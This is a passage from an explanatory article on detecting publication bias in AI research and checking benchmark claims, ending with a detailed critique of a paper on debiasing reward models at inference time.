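| E | 3.0 | 7.0 | 2.3 | Yes |
| F | 3.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | No |

A funnel plot graphs each study's measured gain against its standard error. Large studies have small standard errors and cluster near the true value, while small studies scatter widely on both sides of it, so the complete set looks like a symmetrical funnel. Without studies D and F, one side of the wide end is empty, and the simple average gain rises from 2.0 to 3.75.

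Egger's test checks for this asymmetry by fitting a line,

measured gain = *a* + *b* × standard error,

with more weight on the precise studies. In the complete set, the slope *b* is 0. In the published set, it is 2, because the less precise studies report larger gains. The test asks whether a slope that far from zero could easily be due to chance, though a real analysis would need many more than four studies.

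A slope can also appear when no studies are missing, because small studies may use a stronger intervention or an easier task and so have larger true effects. The test can also fail to detect missing studies. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, simulated 300 studies and then deleted about half of those with nonsignificant or negative results, 118 in total. The average effect rose from 0.30 to 0.36, but Egger's test found no significant asymmetry (*p* = 0.21).

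### Z-curves

The missing studies were easier to see in a histogram of *z*, where a result counts as significant above 1.96 or below −1.96. If nobody selects results, the histogram should be smooth at 1.96, because that cutoff is only a convention. In Bartoš and Schimmack's simulation, the histogram jumped there.

A z-curve estimates how many results are missing from the literature. It first uses the significant results to estimate the expected discovery rate, the average probability that a study of this kind gets a significant result. If most significant results have z-scores barely above 1.96, the typical study probably had little power, and many others should have failed to reach significance. If most z-scores are far above 1.96, there should be few such failures. The z-curve then compares the expected discovery rate with the observed discovery rate, the share of published results that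 are significant.

*Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) gives an example of 100 studies with an average success probability of 50%. Fifty succeed and 50 fail, but only 25 of the failures appear in print. The observed discovery rate is then 50 out of 75, or about 67%, compared with a true rate of 50%. The test for excess significance makes a similar comparison but assumes every study has the same true effect.

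Schimmack's simulations suggest that tests for publication bias often miss it, even with 1,000 studies, when true effects vary a lot and the data don't fit the test's assumptions. A nonsignificant test is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing. Schimmack recommends reporting an interval for the amount of bias, because its upper limit shows how much bias is still consistent with the data. In the simulations, z-curve intervals contained the true amount about as often as they should, while those from a common rival method did so only about half the time. Schimmack helped develop z-curve, so an independent test would be useful.

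### Meta-analyses of AI in which the tests disagree

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) applied some of these tests to experiments in which people work with AI, using 1,955 effects that AI agents collected from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Egger's test found strong asymmetry (*p* < 0.001), with larger effects in smaller experiments. Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies must be added to make the funnel plot symmetrical, added none.

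One test therefore suggests that the average may be inflated, and the other leaves it unchanged. Vaccaro and colleagues say that the trim-and-fill result can't fully resolve the concern. They also excluded preprints and unpublished studies, so if journals favour gains, their collection would have the same bias.

In the same collection's experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Egger's test for that comparison was not significant (*p* = 0.098). Researchers do publish such unfavourable results, at least when they can also report that people with AI did better than people alone.

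*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found the same disagreement in 16 estimates of how much AI coding tools help programmers. Egger's test was again highly significant, and trim-and-fill again added no studies. Differences between settings could explain this without any missing studies. The average effect was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. If the laboratory experiments were also less precise than the other studies, the funnel would be lopsided even with every study included.

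Maier and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry doesn't come from systematic suppression of null results. That is too confident, because studies can be missing even when there are real differences between settings, and trim-and-fill may have failed to detect the missing studies.

Two meta-analyses of AI in education are similarly inconclusive about publication bias. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) found asymmetry in two of its three outcomes, but trim-and-fill added no studies for any outcome. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), on learning mathematics, averaged over several models of publication bias and estimated a 27% probability of bias, which is only weak evidence against it.

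### Why these tests rarely work on benchmark papers

Drawing a funnel plot or calculating *z* requires standard errors. Experiments with human participants normally report means, standard deviations and sample sizes, but machine-learning papers often don't report the information these tests need. Only 25% of the routing papers that compared methods gave repeated runs or intervals for their main comparisons.

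The gains also have no common scale. The routing papers used 228 named benchmarks and 81 metrics, and a 3-point rise in accuracy isn't directly comparable to a 12% fall in latency. Mai and colleagues therefore couldn't pool the results or use funnel plots. They instead counted how many papers claimed an improvement, which gives a tiny gain the same weight as a huge one.

Even if every paper gave its standard errors, Egger's test would need a mixture of precise and imprecise studies, and papers in the same field often use the same test sets. If every paper reports results on the same 500 questions, the standard errors are nearly equal and there is no funnel to inspect. Z-curves don't need this variation, but they assume that researchers select for statistical significance. A benchmark paper usually needs only a score above the baseline, so one would look for a jump in the histogram at zero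 instead. Bartoš and Schimmack treat a jump there as a sign that researchers publish mainly positive results.

Sample size can sometimes be used in place of the standard error. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, studied programs that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech. In several fields, the studies with more data reported lower accuracy, although more data should improve accuracy or leave it unchanged. One likely reason is that accuracy estimates from small samples vary a lot and researchers publish the high ones. Small studies are also more prone to overfitting, in which a program learns quirks of its data that don't carry over to new patients.

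Saidi and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for both problems and estimated the accuracy each field would reach with unlimited data. They then compared the estimates with later, larger studies:

| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later study | Its sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81) | 80% | 1,100 |
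| Autism | 87% (80–93) | 75% | 1,026 |

The later result fell inside the interval for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia but well below it for autism. The correction for autism may have been too small, or the later study may have had a harder set of patients.

### Preregistration and registered reports

Preventing results from going missing is easier than estimating afterwards how many did. Researchers who preregister a study publicly state their hypotheses, experiments and analyses before running it. Readers can then check whether the paper leaves out a planned measure, and the record remains even if the paper never appears. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results, which removes the journal's reason to prefer positive ones.

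Lee describes a psychology study by Scheel and colleagues (2021) in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. The difference is too large to be chance, but researchers chose the format themselves. They may have used registered reports more often for hypotheses they doubted, which would explain part of the difference.

The case for trying registered reports in machine learning is that researchers there face similar incentives, since they also have many choices to make after seeing results, and reviewers reward wins. McGreivy and Hakim want journals and conferences to offer registered reports, and they argue that failing to beat a baseline should never be a reason to reject a paper. The format would also let reviewers object to a weak baseline before anyone has spent money on the experiment. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from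 Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) makes a similar point about early feedback and rising computing costs. Major conferences had already hosted several workshops that accepted only preregistered work. These workshops show that machine learning researchers can work this way, but not that doing so changes the share of positive results as much as it seems to in psychology.

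The main objection to preregistration is that developing a method is exploratory, so a team may try hundreds of settings without knowing in advance which will work. Bell and Kampman reply that the team can register the range of settings and the rule for choosing among them, or explore freely first and register only the final test. The second option suits benchmark comparisons because the team can fix the tasks, the baseline and the trade-offs to measure once the method is finished.

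Delay is harder to avoid. Mai and colleagues say peer review usually takes 6 to 18 months, and a baseline chosen that far in advance may be obsolete when the results come out. Preregistration without journal review avoids the wait but doesn't guarantee publication. Companies may also be unwilling to reveal a method before releasing it.

A plan fixed in advance can still contain an unfair comparison. Sunkavalli's preregistered audit compared LLM judges with human raters, and the result reversed when both scored the same essays. Because the plan was public, readers could tell which comparison came first, but only the unplanned one showed that the first had been misleading.

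## A claim of gains without trade-offs, checked step by step

Most comparisons of AI systems have no preregistered plan, so readers have to judge them from the paper alone. In July 2026, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida published *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* at ACL, a major conference on language processing. They report better scores "without causing trade-offs between evaluation metrics". The paper is a good worked example because this claim is explicit and they disclose enough detail to check much of it.

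### The method and its results

A reward model scores an assistant's answers, and developers use the scores to train the assistant. Reward models often favour surface features such as length, so a long wrong answer can beat a short correct one. The new method, CIRM, corrects a finished reward model without retraining it:

1. Run the reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench, where it has to pick the better of two answers. Record the activation of every neuron (a single unit of the network) and five surface features of each answer: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text.
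2. For each feature, find the *k* neurons with the highest rank correlation with it and the *k* with the lowest.
3. When scoring new answers, replace the activations of those neurons with their median values from step 1.

The selected neurons then have the same values for every answer, so they can't directly favour one answer over another. They made up 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model, GRM, and 0.085% in the other, FsfairX.

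Shinoda and colleagues had each reward model score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, with and without CIRM. They paired the best answer with the worst and used DPO to train two assistants, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, on the pairs. In AlpacaEval 2.0, an LLM judge then compared each assistant's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. This gives a raw win rate and a win rate adjusted for length. In MT-Bench, a judge rated answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. These are the scores without and with CIRM:

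| Assistant and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | 37.53 → 41.89 | 47.47 → 50.13 | 7.45 → 7.53 |
| Llama, FsfairX | 37.78 → 39.49 | 49.74 → 51.19 | 7.64 → 7.62 |
| Gemma, GRM | 58.77 → 59.19 | 57.24 → 56.62 | 8.01 → 7.89 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 55.32 → 57.76 | 58.56 → 60.52 | 8.07 → 8.15 |

Nine of the 12 scores rose and three fell, so the gain isn't quite uniform. Shinoda and colleagues write that the win rates improved "in most cases" and that CIRM maintained or improved MT-Bench scores. The MT-Bench claim is true only if drops of 0.02 and 0.12 count as no change. That is reasonable for such a small test, but the two gains of 0.08 should then count as no change too.

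The claim is also a comparison with two existing corrections for length. A length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character. Locally weighted regression (LWR), from Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimates the typical reward for an answer of a given length and subtracts that. Averaged over the four pairings, the changes from the unmodified reward models were:

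| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench | Scores up / down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM | +2.2 | +1.4 | 0.00 | 9 / 3 |
| Length penalty | +5.4 | −5.3 | −0.07 | 5 / 7 |
| LWR | +3.5 | −2.9 | −0.08 | 6 / 6 |

CIRM had the fewest losses, but the length penalty had a higher length-controlled win rate in all four pairings, so neither dominates the other.

### The questions in order

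It makes sense to check the choice of benchmarks first, because it limits what any of the results can show. Tuning comes next, since it can make a gain appear where there is none. The third step is to consider shared judges and chance, which determine how strong the evidence is. After that, it is usually clear which trade-offs to look for.

| Question | Result | Where the paper covers it |
|---|---|---|
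| Which benchmarks did they choose, and which usual ones are absent? | Undecided | Main text on alignment benchmarks |
| How many versions and settings did they try? | Passes, with two details missing | Method, set-up, Appendices A and B |
| Did they tune the baselines equally? | Passes for the unmodified reward models, fails for the length corrections | Set-up, Appendix B |
| Do the two benchmarks share a judge or a bias? | Undecided, but longer answers are not the cause | Alignment benchmarks, Appendix C, Limitations |
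| How much do scores vary between runs? | Fails | No direct figures, but a related experiment gives a hint |
| Which plausible costs did they not measure? | Passes for reward-model accuracy, undecided for mathematics, reasoning and safety | Reward-model benchmarks, TruthfulQA |

A "fail" here means that the published evidence doesn't meet the standard, not that the result is wrong or that anyone hid anything.

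### Which benchmarks are absent

AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench are standard choices, but similar papers often add Arena-Hard. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reported all three, and Shinoda and colleagues reused its answers and most of its training settings. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same three. Arena-Hard would have helped because Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separates methods poorly. It may have been left out because of cost, which Appendix C gives as the reason for using a different judge on MT-Bench.

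The lack of ability tests matters more, because DPO can make an assistant better at chat and worse at mathematics. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, it raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 40.3% but lowered its GSM8K score from 68.7% to 49.8%. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports two mathematics tests alongside the three chat benchmarks, and *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) reports ten ability tests.

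Huang and colleagues, whose set-up Shinoda and colleagues followed, ran eight ability tests. With Gemma and FsfairX, the average score fell from 63.7 to 55.3 after DPO, and both the length penalty and LWR reduced the loss. These two methods may therefore preserve abilities better than CIRM, but the new comparison doesn't measure this. CIRM could preserve them equally well. There may also have been no loss to prevent, since Meng and colleagues found in a different set-up that Gemma's GSM8K score rose slightly after DPO, from 87.4% to 88.5%.

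### How many versions and settings

CIRM needs a value of *k* for each of the five features. With seven candidate values each, there are 16,807 combinations. Shinoda and colleagues tried 100 of them on the 500 RewardBench examples, which they then excluded from their RewardBench test. The search didn't use AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, so choosing the best of 100 settings shouldn't inflate the gains on those benchmarks.

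Two smaller choices are less clear. Besides the median, they tried replacing activations with zero and giving both answers the activations from one answer. They kept the median because it did best on reward-model benchmarks, but they don't say whether they used separate data for that choice. In Appendix B, they report comparing two batch sizes for Llama and using the better one in every run, without saying which reward model had labelled the data. If that model used CIRM, the choice could slightly favour CIRM.

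### Whether the baselines had equal tuning

For the main comparison, they did. An unmodified reward model has no correction to tune, and every assistant had the same DPO settings.

The length corrections were not tuned equally. CIRM had 100 tuning trials for each reward model, while the length penalty and LWR used settings from earlier papers. Huang and colleagues had already warned that one penalty doesn't suit every reward model, because reward models score on different scales.

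The penalty seems to have been too strong for GRM. Without correction, GRM scored the longer answer higher in 55% of the training pairs that differed in length. CIRM lowered this to 52%, but the penalty lowered it to 26%, a strong bias toward short answers. A lighter penalty would probably have reduced the raw win rate less.

Results on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, also suggest that part of CIRM's advantage comes from its smaller effect. The better-formatted answer is the worse one in Hard pairs and the better one in Easy pairs. With GRM, the penalty gained 5.6 points on Hard pairs and lost 2.7 on Easy ones, while CIRM gained 1.9 and lost 0.5. If the penalty's effects scale with its strength, a penalty one-third as strong would gain 1.9 and lose 0.9, which is much closer to CIRM's result but still slightly worse.

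LWR also did worse in the rerun than in the original experiments. Huang and colleagues reported that length-controlled win rate rose by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. In the rerun with FsfairX, it rose by 5.3 points for both. Different training settings could explain the difference.

The RewardBench results for pairs in which the better answer has more paragraphs also contain a small inconsistency. With GRM, LWR scores 93.68% and CIRM 93.69%. Two different scores on the same pairs can be that close only if there are more than 5,000 pairs, and RewardBench has 2,985, so Shinoda and colleagues seem to have scored the two methods on different sets of pairs. The other figures in that column suggest that this affects only the comparison with the length corrections.

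### Whether the benchmarks share a judge or a bias

GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval and GPT-4o judged MT-Bench. The two models come from the same company and may favor similar responses, but they aren't interchangeable. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that its Arena-Hard results differed significantly from published ones after it replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o as the judge. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge in their Limitations section that LLM judges may share biases with the models they evaluate.

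The two AlpacaEval columns come from the same 805 comparisons, so the three columns of results represent two tests. A bias towards longer answers can't explain the gains, because CIRM changed the average length of the AlpacaEval answers by at most about 2%.

Shinoda and colleagues also ran the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points in three pairings and fell by 0.3 points in the fourth. The changes are small, but they are the only evidence about the trained assistants that doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

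### How much chance could contribute

Shinoda and colleagues report one score per trained assistant, with no standard errors or repeated runs. In related work, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% intervals for its tests of a different correction for reward-model bias.

Meng and colleagues give a rough idea of the noise, reporting a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points for the raw AlpacaEval win rates of similar Llama models. If the standard error of a gain is about the same, the three gains in raw win rate are between 1.0 and 1.9 standard errors, and none reaches the usual threshold of two. The 4.4-point gain in length-controlled win rate for Llama with GRM probably reaches it.

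Scores can also vary between training runs, and one of the paper's experiments suggests they may vary by more than 2 points. Shinoda and colleagues retrained Llama with FsfairX five times, each time leaving one surface feature out of CIRM. Leaving out exclamation marks releases at most 100 of the reward model's 2.2 million neurons, but the length-controlled win rate fell by 2.4 points, more than CIRM's entire gain of 1.7 points in that pairing. Either those 100 neurons matter a great deal, or scores vary this much between training runs.

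Across the five versions, MT-Bench scores ranged from 7.29 to 7.81. That range is more than four times the largest MT-Bench change in the main results, so these scores can't show whether CIRM caused a small gain or a small loss.

The improvements on RewardBench are even smaller. The percentages are consistent with two sets of pairs, 885 in which the better answer is longer and 1,210 in which it is shorter. On each set, CIRM gained a net one or two correct choices.

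### Which costs remain unmeasured

Changing a reward model's activations can reduce its overall accuracy. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the activations of six reward models. Accuracy on RM-Bench fell from about 70% to between 48% and 60%, where 50% is chance. CIRM passes this check, because overall accuracy rose by 0.6 points for GRM and fell by only 0.1 for FsfairX.

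A correction for length can also go too far. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models, trained on data meant to remove a preference for long answers, penalise correct mathematics answers for being wordy. CIRM didn't lower accuracy on the RewardBench pairs in which the better answer was longer, which is some evidence that it doesn't overcorrect.

The effects on the assistants' mathematics, reasoning and safety are unknown. RM-Bench includes safety questions, but Shinoda and colleagues report only combined scores, and they didn't test the trained assistants for safety. Anyone with the trained assistants could settle the mathematics question without further training by running GSM8K on them and applying a non-inferiority test.

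### The narrowest and widest claims

The evidence supports a narrow claim. With one training run per condition, AlpacaEval win rates were higher after CIRM in seven of eight comparisons, and MT-Bench scores showed no consistent change.

The broadest claim the evidence supports is that holding these particular neurons fixed makes a reward model better at training chat assistants, with no sign of a large loss on MT-Bench or TruthfulQA. The evidence doesn't cover mathematics, safety, or a comparison with a well-tuned length penalty.

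The two claims differ on whether fixing the selected neurons caused the gains, and the FsfairX results give a reason to doubt that it did. CIRM barely changed FsfairX's preference for surface features. In the training pairs, the share of preferred answers with more of the feature rose slightly for four of the five features, including length and bold text. FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs fell by 0.8 points. A more selective method from Sun and colleagues, which suppresses internal features linked to formatting, raised accuracy on those pairs by an average of 7.3 points. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that CIRM had little effect on FsfairX because it changed so few neurons. But the assistants trained with FsfairX still improved on AlpacaEval, so something other than reduced bias may have raised their scores.

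The smallest test that could distinguish the two claims is a control with random neurons, using Llama and GRM, the pairing with the largest gain. The control would fix the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer at their medians, relabel the training pairs and train Llama on them. With three training runs each for the unmodified reward model, CIRM and the random control, the test would need nine runs, two of which already exist.

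Length-controlled win rates across the five retrained versions had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If repeated runs vary by the same amount, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 1 point. A true gain of 4.4 points would then be easy to detect, but a gain of 1 point would not. A clear win for CIRM over both the unmodified model and the random control would support the wider claim for this pairing. If random neurons produce the same gain, or the gain disappears when the runs are repeated, only the narrow claim remains.
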